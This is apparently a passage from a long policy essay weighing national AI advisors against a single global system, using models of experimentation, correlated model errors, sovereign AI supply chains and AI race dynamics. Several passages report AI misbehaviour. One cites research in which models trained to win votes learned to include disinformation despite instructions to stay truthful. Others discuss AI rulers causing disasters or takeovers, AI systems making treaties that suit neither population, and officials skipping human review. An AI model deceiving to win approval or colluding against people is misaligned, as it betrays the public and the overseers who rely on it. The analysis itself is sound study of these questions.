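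In Callander and Harstad's model, governments can also free-ride on each other's experiments. More surprisingly, governments may respond by running the wrong experiments. Suppose the two countries that wanted alcohol limits of 2 and 6, with losses squared as before, can each use an AI system to develop a new way of enforcing their limit. Each trial has a 50 per cent chance of success, a success is worth 20 to any country that uses it, and the method works only at the limit where it was tested.

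If the countries test levels 2 and 6, each expects to gain 11 before any deduction for running its trial. If they test 3 and 5, each expects 12, because a country whose own trial fails loses less by copying its neighbour's policy. Suppose the deduction is 8. With tests at 3 and 5, a country that skips its own trial and waits for its neighbour's result expects 5, compared with 12 − 8 = 4 if it runs one. With tests at 2 and 6, it expects 2 if it waits and 3 if it runs a trial. A country can therefore keep its neighbour experimenting by making its own policy less useful to copy.

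For AI advisors, this could mean building a system so closely around one country's laws and records that it would be useless elsewhere. Governments might do that anyway for good reasons. Companies also have a reason to keep a successful system secret, because they would rather sell it than let others copy it.

Callander and Harstad suggest a remedy they call a policy tournament, in which a central authority later imposes a single policy on every district. Each district wants that policy to be its own, so it has more reason to experiment and to choose something its neighbours could accept. Countries could similarly run separate AI advisors for ten years and then all adopt the most successful one. But some would end up with a system they liked less than their own, and they might not keep their promise to adopt it.

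### How good the best of many would be

Suppose the quality of AI advisors follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and everyone can measure it perfectly. The best of 10 systems would then be about 1.54 standard deviations (a measure of how much quality varies) above average, and the best of 100 about 2.51. Having ten times as many systems would put the best one only about 60 per cent further above average.

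In practice, results depend on luck as well as quality. A country might do well because it rained or because the price of copper rose. The system that appears best is then partly the luckiest, and its expected true quality is

m × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where m is 1.54 or 2.51, σ_q is the spread of quality and σ_e is the spread of the luck. With σ_q set to 1, the gains over an average system are:

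| Spread of luck | Apparent best of 10 | Apparent best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Same as quality | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| Twice as large as quality | 0.69 | 1.12 |

If the average advisor gets 80 per cent of its forecasts right and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, then in the noisiest case copying the apparent best of 10 advisors would raise accuracy to about 83 per cent. Copying the apparent best of 100 would raise it to about 84.5 per cent.

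Choosing among ten systems with moderate noise in their results gains almost as much as choosing among a hundred with heavy noise. If luck varies independently from year to year, watching the results for four years instead of one halves its spread, which helps about as much as having ten times as many countries. Shared base models reduce the gain. If 100 countries used three base models, and the base model alone determined quality, there would be only three systems to choose between. Luck would mostly average out, since each would have results from about 33 countries, but the expected gain would be only about 0.80, compared with 1.12 for a hundred separate systems.

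Part of a system's quality may also come from how well it fits one country. If that fit accounts for half of the variation in quality, a country that copies the winner gets half the gain, or 0.34 for the best of 10 in the noisiest case.

How large the noise is depends on what people measure. Suppose a better AI advisor raises economic growth by half a percentage point a year, which would be a remarkable achievement, and that growth in each country varies by 3 points from year to year for other reasons. To tell two countries' advisors apart by the two-standard-error rule would take T years, where

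0.5 ≥ 2 × 3 × √(2 / T)

That gives T = 288. Even if 20 countries used each advisor and their luck were independent, the comparison would take more than 14 years, and both systems would be long obsolete by then. Countries could compare forecasts much faster, so they would probably learn which systems predict well long before they learned which give good advice.

A global system need not be of average quality either. Its builders could test ten candidates before launch and pick the best, just as Mexico's electoral authority would. National systems add a test in actual use, with real ministers and droughts, that continues after launch. That advantage shrinks if countries learn from each other too well. Once every country has copied the best system, they all share its mistakes and have no other system to compare it with.

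### What competition rewards

The calculation so far assumes that people copy systems because they are good. If they instead copy the systems that score highest on something else, such as economic growth, the expected gain in welfare is m times the correlation between that score and welfare. With a correlation of 0.5 and no noise, copying the highest-scoring of 10 systems raises welfare by 0.77. With a correlation of −0.2, it lowers welfare by 0.31, and having more systems to choose from increases the loss, which reaches 0.50 with 100 systems.

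Tax competition is a contest that can leave every competitor worse off. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of business investment and tax it at 30 per cent, so each collects 30. If one country cuts its rate to 20 per cent on its advisor's recommendation and draws 60 units from the other, it collects 20 per cent of 160, or 32, and its neighbour's revenue falls to 12. The neighbour's advisor will then recommend 20 per cent too. Investment spreads evenly again and both governments collect 20, a third less than when they started, even though each cut raised revenue for the government that made it.

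Agrawal and colleagues explain that competition for mobile investment typically leads governments to provide too few public services, and that the threat of migration can reduce support for the poor. But competition can also restrain governments that waste money. They discuss research by Brülhart and Jametti, who found that taxes fell as the number of competing municipalities rose, but only where elected officials had more power over taxes and residents voted on them less directly. If that carries over, competition between national AI systems would do the most good in countries where voters have the least control, which are also the countries where the government can most easily hide the results.

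Elections are another contest in which the winner may not be the best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write vote-winning campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates. Twenty simulated voters compared pairs of statements, and the researchers trained the models on the ones that most voters preferred. When Llama also learned from voters' comments, its statements beat those of the untrained model 54.9 per cent of the time. Although it had explicit instructions to stay truthful, the share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 23 to 25 per cent.

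El and Zou ran similar contests in advertising and social media, and harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. The changes in the election task are small in absolute terms, the models are far weaker than current ones, and real people judged only the advertisements. Still, the models learned to lie because some of the winning statements were false, even though nobody rewarded them for lying. An advisor whose developer trains it to win re-election could learn to lie in the same way.

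Even if no country copies another, selection can still favour some systems over longer periods. If one country's economy grows by 3 per cent a year and another's by 2, the first becomes about 63 per cent larger relative to the second over 50 years. If the faster-growing country followed an AI advisor that ignored overwork and pollution, more of the world's money and weapons would end up under that advisor's influence, even if everyone would rather live in the other country. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that power wins competitions, and power is not the same as goodness. His hardest case is a "locust-like" value system, in which the only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. The problem would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its makers intended.

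Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk about a future with many competing AI systems. He points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has taken over. When one species spreads, others do better by specialising against it. He argues that human values also came out of competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Societies then turned these feelings into ideas such as justice and duty, and AI systems under similar pressure might develop comparable values.

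But Millidge thinks this happens only under certain conditions. The table lists the six he gives, along with ways national AI systems might fail to meet them. Some of these possible failures are his own worries about AI in general, and others come from the way governments work.

| Condition | How national AI systems might fall short |
|---|---|
| The competitors have roughly equal power | One country's system pulls far ahead of the rest |
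| They can gain from dealing with each other | Each system pursues a single goal that conflicts with the others' |
| Cheating is possible, so they need values that discourage it | Systems can inspect each other so well that nobody can cheat |
| They remember past dealings and have reputations | Voters replace an advisor every few years, and its record goes with it |
| They can communicate well | Governments keep their advisors' reasoning secret |
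| They cannot calculate everything, so they rely on general rules | A system works out each time whether breaking a promise would pay |

Failing the third condition might be good, as Millidge says, since a world without cheating has less need of rules against it. Failing the first or last seems most serious. A country with by far the strongest system has little reason to cooperate, although Millidge notes that it could still be weaker than all the others combined. A system that honors agreements only while they benefit it is a dangerous treaty partner.

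Even if AI systems developed loyalty and fairness towards each other, they might not extend them to people. Humans evolved to cooperate with one another but still keep billions of chickens in cages. This matters much more for AI rulers, which could make treaties with each other that suited neither population, than for AI advisors, which depend on people's approval.

### Controlled trials under a global system

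A supporter of a global system can reply that such a system would learn faster than competing countries. It could randomly assign version A to 100 regions and version B to 100 others. Rain and copper prices would then affect both groups equally on average, so they could be separated from the effect of the versions. With the same figures as before, the trial would need about three years to detect a difference of half a percentage point in growth, whereas a comparison of two countries would need 288 years. The system could also share every result at once, and no region could save money by waiting for another to go first.

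Countries would mostly be slow and bad at learning from each other, which is a strong objection to the argument from competition. According to Callander and Harstad, Kollman and colleagues found in computer simulations that decentralised search beats centralised search on moderately complex problems. This is some evidence for the value of separate searches, but a global system could also use decentralised search, and could keep several versions running permanently so that there was always something to compare.

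The weakness of such trials is that the global system, or the body that runs it, would be judging its own work. It would choose which versions to test, what to measure and when to stop. If it compared two equally good versions on 20 unrelated outcomes, and accepted any difference that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, it would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "improvement" (1 − 0.95²⁰). It would also have little reason to test whether a different developer's system, or no system, would do better. A neighbouring country that manages well without an AI advisor provides that comparison even if nobody planned it.

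Governments have the same weakness, since they would also like to report that their national systems succeeded. However, they cannot stop other countries from getting better results, although they can try to keep their own voters from hearing about them.

A global system's members could reduce the problem by handing the trials to an independent body that would publish its measures in advance and give the raw data to outside researchers. Some regions would have to be free to use a rival system or none, and the body's funding could not depend on whether the system was renewed. People would also need to agree to take part, because a region assigned the worse version could suffer for three years so that others can learn.

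Forty countries could use the same method to compare two advisors, with a lottery assigning one of the two to each country. They would still need about 14 years to detect a half-point difference in growth, but they could compare forecasts, hospital waiting times or the cost of a road much sooner. However, it would be hard for a government to accept an advisor assigned by lottery and also let its voters choose one.

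## Whether many systems make fewer mistakes than one

Countries that never copied each other might still gain from having different AI systems, because one system may be right where another is wrong. The classic version of this argument is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, above 50 per cent, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one member. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

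Suppose nine countries must choose between two varieties of rice, and only one variety will survive next year's drought. Each country has an AI advisor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisors err independently, the chance that at least five of them are right is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k advisors out of nine. With 25 advisors, the majority would be right 98 per cent of the time.

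The effect reverses on questions that the advisors usually get wrong. If each of nine advisors is right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 27 per cent of the time. The theorem also does not cover disagreements about priorities. If four advisors put drinking water first and five put crops first, counting votes shows which priority is more common among them, but not which is correct.

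### Separate advisors do not vote

The nine countries have a 90 per cent chance of planting the right rice only if they all follow the majority. If each follows its own advisor, each has a 30 per cent chance of planting the wrong rice, and on average 2.7 of the nine lose their harvest. One shared system with the same accuracy also leads to an average of 2.7 lost harvests.

Using independent systems instead of a shared one changes how the losses are spread. With one shared system, there is a 30 per cent chance that all nine countries are wrong and a 70 per cent chance that all are right. With independent systems, the chance that all nine are wrong is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000, but the chance that all nine are right is only 4 per cent, so at least one country's harvest fails almost every time.

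How failures are spread across countries matters if countries can help each other. Suppose five good harvests are enough to feed all nine countries. Independent systems then lead to a famine 10 per cent of the time, and a shared system 30 per cent of the time. If the countries do not trade food, the average number that go hungry is the same either way.

A global advisor could also spread the risk deliberately, by telling two of the nine countries to plant the variety it expects to fail. The nine countries would then never all lose their harvests at once, but the average number of lost harvests would rise from 2.7 to 3.5. The two countries would probably want to be compensated, because their crops would be more likely to fail than to succeed.

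### Mistakes that harm everyone

A lost harvest mostly hurts one country. Other mistakes could hurt everyone, for example if an AI ruler mismanaged a laboratory and let an engineered virus escape. One such failure anywhere is enough, so adding systems adds risk. If each of 100 systems independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

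A single system with a 1 per cent chance would be far safer. Each of the 100 systems would need a chance of about 1 in 10,000 to match it.

Shared errors reduce this kind of risk, although they make majority votes less useful. If all 100 systems were identical and faced the same situation, they would fail or succeed together, so the chance of a disaster would fall back to 1 per cent.

The 63 per cent also depends on every system being able to cause a global disaster. If only ten of them had access to dangerous viruses, the figure would be about 10 per cent. A global system might have access to every laboratory in the world, so its chance of causing a disaster could be well above 1 per cent. Countries could reasonably want separate systems for crops and very few systems with any control over dangerous laboratories.

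Rival systems might also stop a disaster that one of them started. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that several competing AI rulers are less likely than one to exterminate humanity, because a rival that would lose from the attempt might interfere. In the example, if the others stopped 90 per cent of disasters, the total risk would still be about 10 per cent. They would have to stop 99 per cent to reduce it to the 1 per cent risk from a single system. Stopping that many seems more plausible for a slow takeover that rivals can see coming than for a virus that has already escaped. It also depends on some rivals being willing to protect people, which is a separate argument about power.

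### How often different models make the same mistake

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions all nine advisors give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that on the rest they err independently. The majority is then right

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.78

of the time. The chance that all nine are wrong together rises from 1 in 50,000 to 18 per cent. Even an unlimited number of such advisors could not get above 82 per cent. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a more general result of this kind for language models. If every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more may reduce the error only to a fixed limit above zero.

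Researchers often express the loss as a number of effective votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of systems and ρ is the average correlation between two systems' errors. Nine systems count as nine votes if ρ is 0 and as one vote if ρ is 1. In the example with shared answers, ρ is 0.6, so the nine advisors count as about 1.6 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, came close to testing this example with real models. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the answer most of 100 human readers gave. The average model was right about 68 per cent of the time. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right only 72 per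 cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

Kohli found much the same on two other sets of sentences, where the best model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers.

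Still, all nine models were wrong together on only 5 per cent of the questions, while a typical model was wrong on about 32 per cent. Nine countries that each used a different model would therefore have shared a mistake far less often than if they had all used the same typical one. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the "mistakes" were probably reasonable readings that most people did not share.

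*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, covers over 350 models and uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen a wrong answer at random. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models both get a question wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and people might choose the same ones.

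Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. If that continues, national advisors will become less independent as they improve.

The same study simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. But if 20 countries ranked visa applicants this way, a person whom one system misjudged might be rejected by all the others too.

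Tests in specialised fields give similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' combined answers were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

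Yet all 15 models answered incorrectly on only 1.6 per cent of the questions about Colombian law, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best model alone. Having several systems can therefore make it much less likely that everybody is wrong at once, even where a vote among them is less accurate than the best one.

Forecasting is closer to what a national advisor would do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make three models worth about 1.2 independent votes. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

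This correlation probably overstates how much the models share flaws. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common flaw, because a vote among the three models would not remove it. The models are also old by now.

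### Similar answers to open questions

Governments also ask questions with no single right answer, such as how a city could use less water. If every advisor suggested the same few ideas, consulting many would add little. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models and reports on 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

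Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always look more alike than answers to different ones, because they share a topic and format. They compared answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas and found a typical similarity of about 0.7, with 20 to 32 per cent of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain the whole effect. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

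Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. The models compared time to a river in 80.5 per cent of their answers, sometimes alongside other images such as a sculptor or a pickpocket. Changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. A government that wants more ideas could therefore start by changing the instructions it gives its existing advisor, which costs much less than building another one.

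### The case for diverse groups

Counting votes is only one way to use several systems. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that groups of different AI agents will make deeper discoveries than a single superintelligent one, mainly in science. They give three reasons:

- A group explores more possible solutions. Where one agent's method gets stuck, another agent with a different method may be able to continue.
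- A group is slower to settle on a wrong answer. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and a single influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct.
- A group can be careful and adventurous at once, because some agents can check the evidence while others pursue unlikely ideas.

These benefits depend on how the agents differ and how they work together. The simplest way to make agents differ is to add randomness to one model's answers. Another way is to give copies of a model different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist. Singer and Garzino Demo consider both useful, but they expect errors to be least correlated when agents have different training data and architectures (the basic designs of the models). A model that criticises its own work will usually still have the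 gaps that led to the mistake. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) supports this caution in competition mathematics, where giving copies of a model different reasoning strategies did not solve the problem as it had seemed to.

The agents also need a structure that lets good ideas spread without suppressing unusual ones. A small team could debate a proposal and look for flaws. For larger problems, Singer and Garzino Demo suggest separate groups that publish their results. Other groups would then check those results without knowing how the first group reached them.

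Part of their case rests on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The result assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, which is realistic for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but less so for a tax reform. When the models answered questions about Colombian law, at least one was nearly always right, but the vote often did not select the right answer.

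The argument supports having many agents that differ and work together, but not necessarily one per country. Nine national advisors that kept their reasoning secret would differ but not work together. A global institution could meet both conditions by running nine different systems and letting them challenge each other.

### How separate sovereign AI programmes are

National systems can add independent advice only if countries build them from different parts. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) divides the supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and data, and applications. A country can control one layer and depend on foreign companies for the others.

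Many national AI programmes rely on the same suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 184 government-backed projects. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, it reports that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. If you picked two of the 25 at random, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that both used it.

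Three programmes show how the dependence varies:

| Programme | Base model | Chips | Cloud or computing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1, South Korea | None; trained from scratch | Nvidia | SK Telecom, a Korean company, obtained its own chips |
| Apertus, Switzerland | None; trained from scratch | Nvidia | Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer |
| Sovereign AI in the United Arab Emirates | Varies; at least one project uses Qwen, from China's Alibaba | Nvidia, for Abu Dhabi's government cloud | Oracle, an American company, with the Emirati firm Core42 |

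South Korea and Switzerland have gone furthest towards independence, but their models still run on American-designed chips. Other countries depend on foreign base models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT among the projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM reportedly uses a Chinese base model, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

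The base model is the most important source of shared mistakes, because every advisor adapted from it may inherit its errors. Using Nvidia chips will not cause two countries' advisors to make the same error. If Nvidia stopped selling to both countries, their existing chips would keep working, but they would struggle to replace them or get more.

Dependence on a foreign company's cloud or online model creates another shared risk, because many countries could lose their advisors on the same day. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.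 A country that relied on that model for advice would have had none in the meantime, whereas A.X K1 would have been unaffected.

The shutdown may lead more countries to build their own models. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS led Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems. The number of models trained from scratch was already roughly doubling every year, according to CNAS, and these models now make up about 40 per cent of sovereign model projects.

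All of these models lag far behind the best American and Chinese ones, though. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. A smaller model can still do well at a narrow task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of the Llama models. But advising a cabinet on everything from water to tax is much harder.

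On *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, some of the least accurate models made quite different mistakes from the rest, but they were wrong too often to help much in a vote.

Training from scratch does not guarantee different mistakes either, since models from different developers made similar mistakes in Kohli's tests. The likely causes include similar training methods and overlapping training data, some of it written by other AI models. The developers of A.X K1 used Korean documents that few foreign models were probably trained on, but they also used web pages and synthetic data. *Sovereign AI* (2025) also warns that updates and connections to outside services can gradually make a country dependent again.

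Today's sovereign programmes give countries some protection against losing access to AI, but much less against shared mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how often the main sovereign models fail on the same policy questions. Until somebody does, a government should not treat agreement between its own AI advisor and a neighbour's as strong evidence that both are right.

### A global panel of several systems

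One global institution could put each question to several separately built systems and recommend the majority's answer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already does something similar when it draws on dozens of climate models from different national research centres, although some of the models share code.

The table compares a panel with the other arrangements for the nine countries choosing rice. "Shared answers" means that the systems all give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, as before. The panel rows assume that every country follows the panel.

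| Arrangement | Average number of countries wrong | Chance that all nine are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One shared system | 2.7 | 30% |
| Nine separate systems, independent | 2.7 | 0.002% |
| Nine separate systems, shared answers | 2.7 | 18% |
| Panel of nine systems, independent | 0.9 | 10% |
| Panel of nine systems, shared answers | 2.0 | 22% |

A panel reduces the average number of mistakes, but the mistakes that remain affect every country at once. Countries that value accuracy most would prefer the panel, and those most afraid of all failing together would prefer separate systems. They could also share a panel's forecasts but respond to them in somewhat different ways, for example by planting more than one kind of rice.

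National governments could run such panels by consulting each other's advisors. A global institution would also have a mandate to consider the effects on everyone, and could afford to maintain systems that small countries could not. It would also save each country from having to persuade eight others to share their models.

The panel would gain little if its organisers chose models on accuracy alone. Suppose one system is right 85 per cent of the time. Adding two near-copies of it changes nothing, because all three vote the same way. Adding two weaker but independent systems, right 80 and 75 per cent of the time, raises the majority's accuracy to about 90 per cent. The institution should therefore test candidates on the same new forecasting questions, measure how often they get the same ones wrong, and admit a new member only if it improves the group's results.

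If testing shows that one model is consistently better than the majority, as it was on Colombian law, the panel could follow that model and use the others to check it. Disagreement among the models can warn of a mistake even when voting doesn't improve accuracy. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were right 91 per cent of the time when they all agreed and 63 per cent of the time when they did not. If human experts had answered the disputed questions instead and got 80 per cent of them right, overall accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 83 per cent. But the experts would have had to answer about two-thirds of all the questions, and nobody would have rechecked the 9 per cent of unanimous answers that were wrong.

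The institution could also introduce mistakes. If it asks which rice to plant when the problem is a broken canal, all nine systems may give good answers to the wrong question. Member governments should be able to reword a question or add one. Each system should also record its answer before it sees the others', since a debate could otherwise lead them all to adopt the most persuasive answer.

People may add more independence than another language model. Kohli estimates that ten human readers were worth between four and six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models, although this comparison favours people because human readers also set the right answers. Spiro's forecasting data also favour people. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25, the Metaculus community scored 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161. The human forecasters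 had the advantage of working together and following the news, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Still, a panel of nine AI systems might gain more from adding a group of good human forecasters than from adding a tenth system, provided the people make their forecasts before reading the machines' answers.

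## Racing between countries and shared limits on it

Consulting human forecasters takes time, and a government that waits for them may lose out to one that acts on its AI system's advice immediately. Developers are under similar pressure, because careful testing delays a new system. If every country has its own system, rivalry could make governments and developers less cautious. A single global system would have no rivals, but its developers could still be careless.

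### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies, but suppose they are countries. Each country has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

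c − s

and the country with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A country values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the country does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no country could do better by changing only its own choice.

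Suppose country A has a capability of 0.9, country B has 0.6, and both know this. A will win, but only if it works fast enough that B sees no point in overtaking it. If Δ is the gap between them, here 0.3, A's safety will be

s = Δ / e

With e at 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, so its AI would succeed less than 30 per cent of the time. If B lets A win, A's AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and B values A's success at 0.5, so letting A win is worth 0.3 to B. B therefore gains nothing by overtaking, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. With e at 1, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. The danger is greatest when A and B are closest in capability, and raising B's capability from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the chance of disaster further, to 90 per cent.

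The calculation is different if no country knows anyone's capability, including its own. That may sound odd, but nobody knows how hard it is to build very powerful AI. If there are n countries, cutting safety by a small amount x raises a country's chance of winning by about x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the country had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

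s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster with µ at 1, from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive:

| Countries | Hostility (e) | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
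| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more hostility always makes a disaster more likely. Adding countries usually does too, except when skill matters a lot and each country knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and hostility (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two countries and 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only the less capable countries cut corners in that case, and such a country is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

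Countries are safest when they know least about their own and their rivals' progress, because a country that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. Sharing information so that countries can learn from each other therefore carries a risk. A public ranking of national systems would help governments copy the best one, but rivals would also learn from it how close the race was.

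Newer models complicate this finding. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms may race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy might therefore reduce the danger when there is no agreement to slow down, but make such an agreement harder to keep.

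The 2013 model shows that rivalry can make countries take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes that countries choose their precautions once, that the winner takes everything, and that precautions have no drawback except slowing development. The model cannot be used to estimate how often real governments would take such risks.

### Pressure to skip human review

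The same reasoning may apply to governments that already have a working AI advisor. Suppose a drought leads two countries to buy wheat abroad. Each country's advisor recommends a purchase, and 2 per cent of its recommendations contain a mistake that would cost $500 million. If officials spend three days reviewing the advice, they catch these mistakes and save $10 million on average. But the price rises as soon as one country buys. The country that buys first pays nothing extra and the other pays an extra $30 million. If they buy at the same time, each pays an extra $15 million. A country's average cost, in millions of dollars, is then:

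| | The other country reviews | The other country acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| It reviews | 15 | 30 |
| It acts at once | 10 | 25 |

Each country saves $5 million by skipping the review, whatever the other does. But if both skip it, each loses $25 million, compared with $15 million if both do the review. Officials who stop reviewing advice to save time also turn their AI advisor into an AI ruler, even if the law still calls it an advisor.

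The pressure to skip review depends on how much a country gains by acting sooner. If 4 per cent of the recommendations contained mistakes, a review would save $20 million, more than the $15 million a country gains by acting sooner, and both governments would keep it. Many public decisions are not urgent. No country gains much by being first to change its school curriculum, for example. The pressure would be strongest in trade, finance, cyber defence and war.

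All of this is inference, since nobody seems to have studied whether governments shorten their reviews of AI advice because a rival has done so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related prediction about officials developing AI, who might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of it if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would encourage secrecy, which would make the risks harder to debate in public.

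### What people do in simulated races

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking more risks themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

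Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment supported neither of the main predictions they had registered in advance. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 players, the clearest pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. In the most detailed version of that analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

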